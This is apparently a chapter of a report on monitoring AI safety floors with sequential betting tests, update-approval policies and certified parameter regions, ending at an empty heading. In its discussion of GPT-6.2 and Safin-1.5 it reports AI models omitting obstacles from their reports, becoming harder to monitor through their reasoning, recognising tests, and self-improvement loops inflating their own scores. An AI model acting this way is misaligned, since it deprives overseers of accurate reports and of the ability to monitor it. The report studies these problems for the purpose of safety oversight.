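Pooling all the answers collected so far delays false alarms from repeated testing but does not prevent them. According to *Testing Hypotheses in Particle Physics* (2014), someone who repeats an ordinary test after every new observation will eventually reject a true hypothesis with probability 100%, although this can take an extremely long time. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments in which nothing had any effect and checked the results every 10 respondents, from 100 to 2,500.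 The ordinary test produced false positives far more often than its nominal rate of 5%, while a test designed for repeated checking stayed below 5%.

With a Bonferroni correction, the company could divide its 5% among 52 weekly tests, but nothing would be left for the 53rd week. A sequential test lets the company check after every answer for as long as it likes.

### A test built from bets

The company starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that answers will be harmful. After each graded answer, it multiplies its wealth by

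1 + λ(L − δ),

where L is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the bet. It raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20.

With δ = 1% and λ = 4, each safe answer multiplies the wealth by 0.96 and each harmful one by 4.96. Two harmful answers among the first seven are enough to trigger an alarm, as are three among the first 47 or four among the first 87.

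To see why false alarms are rare, suppose the failure rate p is at most δ. The average multiplier, 1 + λ(p − δ), is then at most 1, so no bet is profitable on average. Suppose also that the company stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Its expected wealth is still at most 1, because stopping early can't make unprofitable bets profitable on average. Wealth is never negative, so if q is the chance of ever reaching 20, the expected wealth is at least 20q. Therefore 20q ≤ 1, and q is at most 5%, a result known as Ville's inequality.

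The proof requires λ to be between 0 and 1/δ, so that the wealth can't fall below zero, and requires the company to choose each bet before it sees the answer. The answers don't have to be independent, as long as each one's chance of failure, given everything before it, is at most δ. For Y, whose rate is half the limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is below 1%.

When the floor breaks, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

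g = p ln(1 + λ(1 − δ)) + (1 − p) ln(1 − λδ)

per answer, so the alarm comes after roughly ln(1/α)/g answers. If the failure rate is 5% from the start, g is 0.0413 and the delay is 3.00/0.0413, or about 73 graded answers. The true average is nearer 90, because a harmful answer usually carries the wealth well past 20.

If the failure rate rises only to 2%, twice the limit, the same bets lose money, because bets with λ = 4 make a profit only when the rate is above about 2.5%. The wealth typically halves every 87 answers, and the chance that the alarm ever sounds is at most 46%. With λ = 1, the alarm sounds after about 765 answers at a 2% failure rate.

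The company doesn't know in advance how large a rise will be, but it can put half of its starting wealth on each value of λ. *E-detectors* (2022), which extends betting tests to detecting changes, uses mixtures of this kind. The table shows the approximate delays, measured in number of graded answers.

| True failure rate | λ = 4 | λ = 1 | Half on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | may never sound | 765 | 940 |
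| 5% | 73 | 121 | 89 |
| 8% | 33 | 65 | 41 |

### Changes that come late

These delays assume that the floor is already broken when monitoring starts. While Y is still safe, the λ = 4 bets shrink the wealth, typically to about 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 1,000 answers at a 0.5% failure rate. If the rate then jumps to 5%, the wealth has to recover from that loss first, so the alarm takes about 860 more answers instead of 73.

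A simple repair is to top the wealth up to 1 before any bet that would otherwise start with less. This removes the 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but if the alarm threshold is H, the average number of answers before a false alarm is at least H. With H = 10,000, the company would detect a jump to 5% after about 220 answers, however long the system had been safe. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the same trade-off in general terms, saying that limiting the chance of any false alarm often means a longer delay.

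### Monitoring when the shift is unknown

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the betting test without assuming anything about how the data change. Their null hypothesis, the claim that an alarm rejects, is that the expected loss at every step, given the past, is at most the limit. They adjust the bet as results come in:

λ = (m − δ) / (v + (m − δ)²),

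where m and v are the mean and variance of the losses so far, and λ must stay between 0 and 1/(2δ). This formula is cautious when failures are rare. With m = 5% and δ = 1%, it gives a λ of about 0.8, and the alarm would take about 137 answers instead of 73.

The researchers set both the risk limit and the false-alarm limit at 10% and tried the method on three streams of data. The first mixed a growing share of house-number photos into the kind of everyday images a classifier was trained on. The second consisted of satellite images from the years after another classifier's training data ended, and the third consisted of readings from a ship's turbine as it wore out. Each system had an adjustable threshold, and the researchers monitored many threshold settings at once. The table compares their test with an alarm that sounds whenever the observed average loss exceeds the limit, with one label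 per step. Some versions used only the last 50 steps.

| Stream | Data used | Delay, betting test | Delay, observed average | Settings where the average gave too many false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar images | all | 563 | 408 | 4% |
| Unfamiliar images | last 50 steps | 349 | 77 | 71% |
| Satellite images | all | 262 | 166 | 2% |
| Satellite images | last 50 steps | 239 | 101 | 6% |
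| Turbine | all | 1,416 | 1,373 | 0% |
| Turbine | last 50 steps | 394 | 146 | 9% |

The betting test gave no false alarms in these experiments. With 50 trials per setting, that puts each setting's false-alarm rate below about 6%, within the 10% allowed. The detection delays varied widely, with a standard deviation of 313 steps for the satellite images when the test used all the data. Forgetting old results shortened most delays, but it amounts to starting a new test at every step, so Ville's inequality no longer bounds the false-alarm rate over the whole stream.

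More labels per step also shortened the delay. On the unfamiliar images, with a 50-step memory, 10 labels per step cut it from 349 steps to 176, but this took about five times as many labels.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many from an automated grader. At each step, their estimate of the risk is

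H + η(B − A).

H is the average loss on the human-labelled cases, A is the automated grader's average on the same cases, and B is its average on the cases without human labels. A and B have the same expected value if both sets of cases come from the same population, so the grader's bias cancels out. When the grader tends to agree with people, the correction removes some of the noise in H. The method sets η (eta) from earlier data, and η shrinks when the grader is uninformative.

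The null hypothesis is that the average risk since release never exceeds the risk before release by more than a set tolerance. The floor is therefore relative to performance before release. The alarm sounds when a lower bound on the average risk since release exceeds the tolerance plus an upper bound on the risk before release. The lower bound remains valid however often someone checks it.

In the main experiments, each step had one human-labelled case and 15 without human labels. As noise in a stream of images increased, the average risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and a test using only the human labels did so at about step 800. A method without any labels, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), raised no alarm during the experiment. When a small language model began to receive harder questions, the average risk passed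 the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, and the test using only human labels at about step 530. The automatic labels shortened the delay by 20% in the image experiment and 12% in the language model experiment.

A better grader helped more. With GPT-4.1 grading the language model, the alarm came at step 450 on average, compared with step 509 when a small open-weight model was the grader. The false alarm rate stayed below the 15% target throughout a separate run in which the risk never passed the limit. But the main experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, five times the company's α, and lowering that chance would lengthen the delays.

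### An average can hide a recent failure

The language model began to get harder questions at step 200, but its average risk since release didn't pass the limit until step 280. The alarm came about 300 steps after the questions got harder and 220 steps after the average passed the limit.

The gap grows with the length of the safe period. If Y gives 10,000 answers in category D at a 0.5% failure rate and then starts failing 5% of the time, its average since release passes 1% only after another 1,250 answers. Until then, the floor is broken, but an alarm would count as false because the null hypothesis about the average is still true. Zhang and colleagues chose to test the average in order to detect lasting deterioration and not momentary violations. For a safety floor, the company should test the current failure rate, as Timans and colleagues do, and prevent old successes from delaying the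 alarm.

### Labels that arrive late or never

A test can't react to a failure that nobody has labelled. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier for mental health data whose performance deteriorated. A detector that monitored for a drop in precision fired soon after the deterioration began if labels were available immediately, but it never fired during the simulation if labels were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental health outcomes.

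During such a delay, a company may rely on signs that need no labels, such as the model's own confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates typically become too optimistic when the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, which is when the company most needs a warning. Zhang and colleagues also adapted their method to labels that arrive only every k-th step. The adapted method still gave earlier alarms than human labels alone, but its guarantee is weaker because it relies on the label-free method's assumptions for the steps between labels.

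Missing labels are a bigger problem when failures are less likely to be labelled than successes. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) notes that ignoring unlabelled cases generally biases the result unless labels are missing completely at random. If the company relied on complaints, and users reported only one harmful answer in five, a true failure rate of 5% would look like 1%, and the monitor would probably not raise an alert. Users who asked for something dangerous and got it are unlikely to complain.

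In medicine, the system can also change the outcome that would serve as its label. If a doctor treats a patient because of its warning, nobody learns what would have happened without treatment. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a partial solution for medical imaging. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and people review the cases where those diagnoses disagree with the system's. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so someone has to check them.

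### Rare groups and harm before the alarm

Category D makes up 1% of traffic. If people grade a random 1% of all answers, collecting 73 from D takes 730,000 requests. About 7,300 of those requests belong to D, and at a 5% failure rate, about 365 will have received harmful answers before the alarm. Grading a larger share of D reduces this harm. If people grade one in ten answers in D, the test still needs 73 labels, but users will have received only about 37 harmful answers before the alarm.

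Monitoring all four categories separately at 5% each could raise the chance of a false alarm to 20%. The company can avoid this by averaging the four wealths and raising the alarm when the average reaches 20. As *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains, an average of such measures of evidence needs no multiplicity correction. If the other three categories contribute nothing, the wealth in D must reach 80, and the delay in detecting a rise to 5% grows from 73 answers to about 106.

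A company can also limit early harm by giving a new version to a few users first. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) reports that Netflix does this with its software and uses sequential tests to stop faulty releases before they reach everyone. Software errors show up almost immediately, but it may take a person to recognize a harmful answer.

### Rolling back

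After an alarm, the company can return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. This helps if an update caused the problem. If a change in users' requests caused it, the earlier version may fail too.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, simulated a system that handed all its work to a safer fallback after an alarm. The limit was a 5% failure rate, and the system's rate rose from 2% halfway through 2,000 tasks. When it rose to 20%, the alarm always sounded, after 55 tasks on average, and total failures fell from 220 to 41. When it rose to 8%, the alarm sounded in only 45% of runs, after an average of 490 tasks, and failures fell only from 100 to 84.

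The fallback also has a cost, such as paying people to do the work. In the simulation, withdrawing after the smaller rise was worthwhile only if the fallback's cost per task was below 7% of the harm from a failure. After the larger rise, the break-even point was 19%. A company that counts only failures will miss this cost, although one with a fixed safety floor may decide to pay it anyway.

Rollbacks can fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested upgrades to AI systems that control robots and introduced disturbances such as sensor noise after activation. Rollbacks succeeded 79.6% of the time. The robots only partly recovered their ability to complete tasks, though they seldom continued to act unsafely.

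### Restricting the system

If only category D is affected, the company can block those requests or send them to people, and keep the assistant running for everyone else. How well a restriction works depends on its timing as well as the alarm's accuracy. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that interrupt robots during a task. One had a false-alarm rate of only 2.3%, but *RESCUE* estimated that acting on its alarms did more harm than good. Another was set for a 5% false-alarm rate but had a rate of 26.5% in use.

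Responding automatically to a monitor's alarms can increase a system's errors. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, attached a betting test to software that continually corrected forecasts of quantities such as weather and traffic. Their test checked for any departure from exchangeable data, not for a high failure rate. It fired in all 135 runs on real data and all 60 runs on artificial data without drift, because the forecasting system's own scores were not exchangeable. Each alarm made the software adapt more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made the error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor.

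The company's test doesn't assume exchangeable data, so it would not fail for that reason. The company should still try out the whole procedure, including the response, on periods when nothing was wrong.

### Testing again

Before restoring the system, the company needs new evidence that the floor holds. The answers that triggered the alarm give a poor estimate of the failure rate, because the test stops just after a harmful answer. If the alarm came after two failures in seven answers, the estimated rate would be 29%, even if the true rate were 5%.

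Timans and colleagues describe a release test that reverses the bets and can run for as long as necessary. The company multiplies its wealth by 1 + λ(δ − L), so safe answers make money, and declares the floor met when the wealth reaches 1/ε. With the largest possible bet, this takes 299 safe answers in a row, the same as the ordinary test, and a single failure ends the test. With λ = 0.5, the company can keep adding cases after a failure without raising the 5% error probability. Candidate Y would eventually pass, after about 1,900 answers on average. The test works only if the failure rate stays the same during and after it.

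deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of repair and retesting, with 400 cases per test, where 30% of the repaired versions had a failure rate exactly at the limit and the rest were safely below it. Testing each version at the full 5% level approved at least one of the versions at the limit in 23% of the simulated sequences. Halving the permitted error probability each time cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of the safe versions passed.

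## Keeping a floor through repeated updates

When a company regularly replaces its assistant, each new version could be a little less safe than the last without triggering an alarm. A finite test can show only that the new version is unlikely to be worse than the old one by more than some margin, so a company that compares each update with the version it replaces has to decide how large a loss of safety to allow.

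Suppose the company allows the rate of harmful answers in category D to rise by up to 0.2 percentage points per update. It starts with candidate Y, at 0.5%, and every update uses the whole allowance. The rate rises to 0.7%, then 0.9%, then 1.1%, so the third update breaks the 1% floor. After ten updates the rate is 2.5%. More accurate tests would not have prevented this, because every comparison was correct. Even for a single update that is as safe as the previous version, the company needs about 15,400 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of confirming that the update is within the allowance.

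Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial checks that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each drug that passes becomes the standard for the next trial, a series of successful trials can end with a drug far worse than the first.

### Which version to compare with

The outcome depends on the reference version. Suppose the first version had a failure rate of 0.5% in D, a later one reached 0.1%, and the latest is at 0.3%. With a margin of 0.2 points, the next update could have these rates:

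| Compared with | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|
| The latest version | 0.5% |
| The first version | 0.7% |
| Every approved version | 0.3% |
| The absolute floor alone | 1% |

If the company always compares an update with the latest approved version, the limit can rise with every update. If it compares with the first version, the limit stays at 0.7%, but all improvement since then can be lost. If it compares with every approved version, the best of them sets the limit, so later updates can lower it but not raise it.

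*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates six policies for approving updates. At each time step, a developer proposes a new version of a program that classifies patients, and the policy decides whether to adopt it. The simulation measures the program's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update is "acceptable" relative to an earlier version if it is at most 5 percentage points worse on either measure and better on at least one.

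| Policy | What an update has to show |
|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing |
| Reset | That it is acceptable relative to the latest approved version, at the 5% level |
| Baseline | That it is acceptable relative to the first version, at the 5% level |
| Bad Approval Count (BAC) | That it is acceptable relative to every approved version, under a limited error budget |
| Bad Approval and Benchmark Ratios (BABR) | The same as BAC, but proven improvements enlarge the budget |
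| Fixed | No update can pass |

BAC works as follows:

1. Give each proposed version a share of the error budget.
2. Compare it with the approved versions, oldest first, on data collected after the developer proposed it. Stop at the first failure.
3. Repeat the comparisons as more data arrive, until a deadline.
4. Adopt the version if it passes every comparison.
5. Return its share to the budget once the test drops out of a window of 15 time steps.

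A bad update has to pass every comparison within a test, including the one it should fail, so the comparisons need no further correction. The same reasoning applies to the four floors. The budget keeps the expected number of bad approvals in any window at or below 0.2, where a bad approval is an update that is unacceptable relative to at least one version approved earlier. If the developer spreads the budget evenly, each proposal gets an error probability of about 1.3%.

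### What the simulations found

The table shows sensitivity in four of the five simulations. The first two columns show the value at the end of the run, and the last two show the average over the run.

| Policy | Steady decline | Ups and downs | Growing data | Large improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | uninformative | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
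| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |

In the first simulation, each proposal lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one proposal to the next. Each update was acceptable relative to the one before it, but two in a row lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Reset adopted about nine updates over 200 time steps, and sensitivity ended 7 points below where it began. Baseline, BAC and BABR each lost only about one point.

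Baseline's weakness appeared in the second simulation, where the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately declined and improved. The first version identified only about 70% of sick patients, so almost any later version looked acceptable by comparison. Baseline accepted worse versions as readily as better ones. It made about 42 updates and finished 5 points below BAC, which made about two.

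Reset did slightly better than BAC in every column except the first, which reports a simulation the researchers designed to produce bio-creep. A developer whose proposals mostly improve the product therefore has little to gain from the stricter policy. But a product can steadily decline even if its manufacturer has no bad intentions. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer might use fewer inputs to make its software cheaper or simpler, or repeatedly overfit its training data.

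Caution also has a drawback when the current version is poor. In the third simulation, the developer retrained the same model on a growing dataset, and all the policies that allowed updates ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%. Averaged over the run, however, sensitivity was 92.2% under Blind and 82.5% under BAC. Because BAC delayed updates until there was proof, the software missed sick patients whom a newer version would have identified.

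BABR was meant to reduce this drawback. An update that proves better than the previous benchmark on the measures becomes the new benchmark and adds to the error budget. Ordinary approvals don't add to it, because a developer could then increase the budget by switching back and forth between two equivalent versions. The extra budget made little difference in these simulations.

### If the population changes

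The guarantees for BAC and BABR assume that the population and data source stay constant, that the monitoring data represent current patients, and that the individual tests are valid. In the fifth simulation, Feng and colleagues let the versions' performance rise and fall over time. As long as every proposal stayed worse than the current version, BAC almost never approved one. When the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC adopted updates that looked better only temporarily. Sensitivity under BAC then averaged 68.7% over the run, compared with 71.2% for software that never changed, and the gap at the end was 14 percentage points.

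The researchers recommend checking that the ranking is reasonably stable before using either policy. To do this, the company must keep its old versions working and run them on current prompts alongside each update. It can't rely on old scores, because a new version could look worse only because users now send harder requests.

The window also limits the guarantee, since an average of 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps still permits about one every 75 steps. With an infinitely long window, spent budget would never be restored, so the tests would eventually become too strict for almost any update to pass. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

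### A budget for an absolute floor

An absolute floor allows a simpler scheme. The company can limit the chance that it ever releases an update that breaks the 1% floor by giving update number t an error probability of

ε_t = 6ε / (π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these probabilities never total more than ε, however many updates there are. Halving the error probability each time also keeps the total within 5%, but the tests become stricter much faster. The table assumes that the company picks one candidate before each test and always uses fresh prompts.

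| Update | Clean prompts per category, slow schedule | Clean prompts per category, halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 348 | 368 |
| 10th | 806 | 988 |
| 52nd | 1,134 | 3,885 |

After a year of weekly updates, the company would need a little over three times as many clean prompts as in the first test of the first schedule. To let good candidates through, it would again need longer tests that allow some failures. This budget protects the 1% limit but allows a slow rise from 0.5% towards 1%, so the company may also want to compare each update with earlier versions.

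### Agreeing on changes in advance

Medical regulation provides an example of rules for updates. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval, and it reviewed each later modification separately. In 2019 it proposed that manufacturers submit, along with a product, a list of the changes they expect to make and a plan for checking them. Once the FDA has approved both, the manufacturer can deploy changes that follow them without another review. In 2023 the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published guiding principles for these "predetermined change control plans". Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, describe the FDA as requiring manufacturers to demonstrate in advance that the planned updates are safe.

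One of Feng and colleagues' examples is ContaCT, software that looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. At approval it had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. An update plan could let the manufacturer later train it on more images, as long as both measures stay within stated margins. Adding information from patients' health records would need more care, because hospitals change how they keep records over time.

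For the company's assistant, a plan could permit retraining on new conversations and changes to the content filter. The plan would specify the floor in each category, the reference versions, the error budget and what happens after a failed test. A change the plan doesn't cover, such as letting the assistant control a web browser, would need a new review.

How much protection such a plan gives depends on the rule it contains. The 2019 proposal did not specify a statistical design, and a plan that compared each update only with the latest version would allow bio-creep even if the manufacturer followed it exactly. Manufacturers also have a reason to make the list of permitted changes as broad as they can. Some updates can't be checked promptly. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer that its developer was evaluating against diagnoses made within 30 months, so each monthly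 update would be replaced long before anyone knew how well it worked.

### Uneven changes in safety

All these rules compare measures that someone chose, and an update can improve one measure of safety while worsening another. Papers from 2023, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite, showed that fine-tuning can weaken a language model's safeguards even when the user means no harm. More recent work has measured how selective the damage can be.

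*Safin-1.5* (Zheng, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether hazardous knowledge removed from a model stays removed after further training. The researchers started with a model that correctly answered 82.6% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 58.3% of those on hazardous cybersecurity. Guessing would give 25%. They then removed the knowledge in two ways. The conventional method, unlearning, adjusts the parameters that hold the knowledge. The other uses the model's many small networks, called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. The researchers concentrated the hazardous knowledge in extra experts and deleted those. Each version then received the same 250 million tokens of ordinary training.

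| Method | Biology, before and after training | Cybersecurity, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning | 56.9% → 81.7% | 32.7% → 47.2% |
| Experts deleted before training | 36.2% → 64.0% | 29.5% → 41.8% |
| Experts restored for training, then deleted again | 36.2% → 40.8% | 29.5% → 32.5% |

Ordinary training undid almost all of the unlearning in biology and more than half of it in cybersecurity. A developer watching only the unlearned model's score on a general knowledge test would have missed this, because the score only moved from 82.0% to 82.4%. Restoring the extra experts for each update and then deleting them kept about 90% of the unlearning, because much of what the model relearned went into those experts.

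OpenAI's recent releases show that an update to a commercial model can improve some behaviors and worsen others. In November 2026 it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Both new models matched GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions, but this doesn't change the models themselves.

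Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes further differences from the models' system card, the safety document released with them. OpenAI had observed regressions in resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests in response. OpenAI's safety overview of the previous update, GPT-6 Astra, describes it as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it was also more likely to stay within its authorized scope, but harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

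| Property | From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Better | Regressions, then adjustments |
| Ease of monitoring its reasoning | Worse | Worse in some tests |
| Mentioning obstacles | No comparison | Worse in two tests |

Monitoring became harder in both updates. Two updates don't establish a trend, and the tests may have differed, but a developer who compares each new model only with the version before it would miss this pattern. A developer with a floor for monitorability would also compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol.

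Mowshowitz argues that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. The system card supports the first reason, since GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did. An unchanged score is weaker evidence of alignment when the model detects tests more often.

### Loops that approve their own changes

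Some AI systems now propose and adopt their own updates. A typical loop rewrites the system's instructions, scores the new version on a small set of questions, and keeps it if the score goes up. Suppose a rewrite changes one answer in ten and lowers true accuracy by 1 percentage point. On 16 questions, it will still score higher than the current version about 28% of the time. If every rewrite were like this and the loop drew new questions each time, accuracy would fall by about 0.3 points per round on average, even though each adopted change would appear to raise it by at least 6 points.

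In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied loops in which small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model received its current instruction and some questions it had got wrong, and wrote four new instructions. The loop scored these on a fixed set of 16 to 256 questions. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the model and task.

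In experiments whose design was fixed in advance, loops with 16 questions ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. When the task was sorting bank customers' requests, scores in the 16-question loops rose by an average of 12.5 points while true accuracy fell by 0.6. Using more questions also led to better instructions for classifying questions by type, where the smaller model's true gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but made no clear difference on school mathematics.

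One might expect a stricter acceptance rule to help. Hu and Tang compared several with the greedy rule, which adopts the best-scoring rewrite whenever it beats the current version:

| Rule, with 16 questions | When it adopts the best rewrite | True accuracy compared with greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated gate | When its estimated true gain, given results from earlier runs, is positive | 2.1 points lower |
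| Select, then confirm | When it wins on one half of the questions and beats the current version on the other | 1.6 points lower |
| Significance test | When the gain is significant at the 5% level | 7.4 and 12.3 points lower for two models on question classification |

The differences in the first two rows are averages over four settings and could be due to chance. Still, none of the rules reliably improved on the greedy one over whole runs. This may be partly because a version adopted through luck has an inflated score, which later rewrites have to beat. This makes the greedy rule stricter even without a correction. Reusing questions also voids the significance test's 5% guarantee, and so does testing only the best of four rewrites.

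A separate check did help. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. This added a tenth to the cost of a loop with 16 questions, removed the average bias in the reported gain, and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But 64 questions are too few to establish a floor, because even with no failures the upper bound on the failure rate would be 4.6%. If a loop changes the company's assistant, the final version therefore still has to go through a full release test.

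These experiments measured accuracy and changed only instructions. The loop behind Safin-1.5 retrains the model itself to make it safer. In each round, it attacks the current model, trains new versions on the attacks that succeeded, and adopts the version with the largest safety gain among those that satisfy three conditions:

- attacks succeed less often than against the current model;
- the share of harmless requests it fully answers is no more than a set tolerance below that of the original model;
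- its score for following instructions is also no more than that tolerance below the original model's.

If no version qualifies, the loop keeps the current model and stops. Zheng and colleagues tie the last two conditions to the original model so that small losses can't accumulate from round to round. Safety, however, is compared with the current model, which can change each round. When that model already resists most of the original attacks, the loop measures the safety gain on harder ones and lets the success rate of the original attacks rise by up to a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2 points, that rate could rise by a full point over five rounds. As in the greedy rule, the safety gain only has to be above zero.

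The resulting model resisted some attacks much better than its predecessor, Safin-1. An attack that tampers with the model's safety reasoning succeeded 14% of the time, down from 82%, and an attack spread over several turns succeeded 32% of the time, down from 65%. On HarmBench, however, the attack success rate rose from 0.25% to 1.25%. If the test used all 400 HarmBench prompts, this is an increase from one failure to five, which could be chance. The loop also made the model refuse more. It fully answered 86.8% of harmless requests after the loop, down from 95.2% before, so either the tolerance was wide or the data used for checking missed much of the loss.

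Some changes never pass through an approval rule. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that save memories, tools and procedures for later use. In some experiments, experience from harmless tasks made such agents less safe. A note that was harmless when the agent saved it can become dangerous if the agent later treats it as an instruction. A company that tests only new model versions would miss this, so it should also count changes to an agent's stored memory and tools as updates.

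### Certifying a region of parameters

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to avoid testing every update. They certify a whole region of possible models around the current one, and then keep every update inside it. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. The region T has to contain the current parameters and satisfy

expected loss of θ′ ≤ δ for every θ′ in T.

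The simplest region is a box, which gives each parameter a lowest and a highest permitted value. The method has four steps:

1. Start with a box around the current parameters.
2. For each test case, calculate a range that contains every output the model could give with parameters in the box. If a parameter lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and its input is 3, their product lies between 5.7 and 6.3. The calculation passes such ranges from layer to layer.
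3. Use the ranges to bound the average loss for the worst parameters in the box. Enlarge the box as far as this bound allows, and certify the final version.
4. Train on new data with any method, and move any parameter that leaves the box back to the nearest permitted value.

One certificate covers all the repeated updates, so the company has to account for its error probability only once. Suppose it fixes a box and then draws 299 fresh cases, and the calculation shows that no model in the box can fail on any of them. Then, with 95% confidence, every model in the box has a failure rate of at most 1%. The paper uses Hoeffding's inequality, which would need 14,979 cases for the same claim.

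So far the method works only at a small scale. The researchers applied it to a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, to the last layer of an image classifier called ResNet18, and to single layers that classify text using the fixed outputs of language models. None of these systems generates text. In deeper networks, the calculated ranges become much wider than the true ones, so the boxes leave almost no room for changes in the early layers.

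A certified box can also prevent useful learning. In one experiment with digits, a network confined to its box reached only 20% accuracy on a second task. When the researchers used some data from that task to decide which parameters needed room to change, accuracy rose to as much as 73%. A developer can do this only for updates it has already planned.

The certificate covers the property and population that the developer tested, and it lapses if a later update moves the parameters outside the certified region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that model publishers could use such regions to let customers fine-tune safely. This would work on a service where the publisher runs the training and enforces the limits, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can train without those limits.

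## Who sets floors for frontier models and how they are enforced

The companies that build the most capable AI models write most of their own safety requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published a framework for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. None of these frameworks states its main requirement as a maximum failure rate, so an outsider can't test a model before release to see whether it passes.

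AI companies' safety frameworks rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something a model might be able to do, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares the frameworks of 12 companies. Nine include capability thresholds, and nine include conditions for halting deployment. Only two companies, xAI and Magic, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft defended its qualitative thresholds as more flexible while methods of assessing risk are still developing.

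For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. In version 2.2 of its framework, Anthropic asked whether a model could "significantly help" people with basic technical training. Google asks whether a model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". Experts can apply these descriptions, but two groups of experts with the same test results could disagree about what "meaningful" or "significantly" requires.

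A safety floor would apply at the next step, as a limit on how often the safeguards fail. The wording for that step is just as general. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model that reaches the "High" threshold is deployed, and also during development if the model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold.

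OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers Californian and European rules. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable events that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. This definition specifies the size of the harm but not how probable such an event may be.

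| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | High and Critical capabilities | Capability thresholds, assessed in risk reports | Critical Capability Levels |
| Maximum failure rate | None | None | None |
| Who can stop a release | Company leadership and a board committee | Senior executives, the board and a trust | Internal governance bodies |
| Updates | Can be held back, as GPT-6.1 Astra was | Risk reports every three to six months, plus reports on new models | Repeated evaluations |
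| Internal use | A separate stage with its own protections | Review before internal deployment | Review of some large-scale deployments |

The Google column describes version 3.0 of its framework, from 2025.

### OpenAI's decisions in 2026

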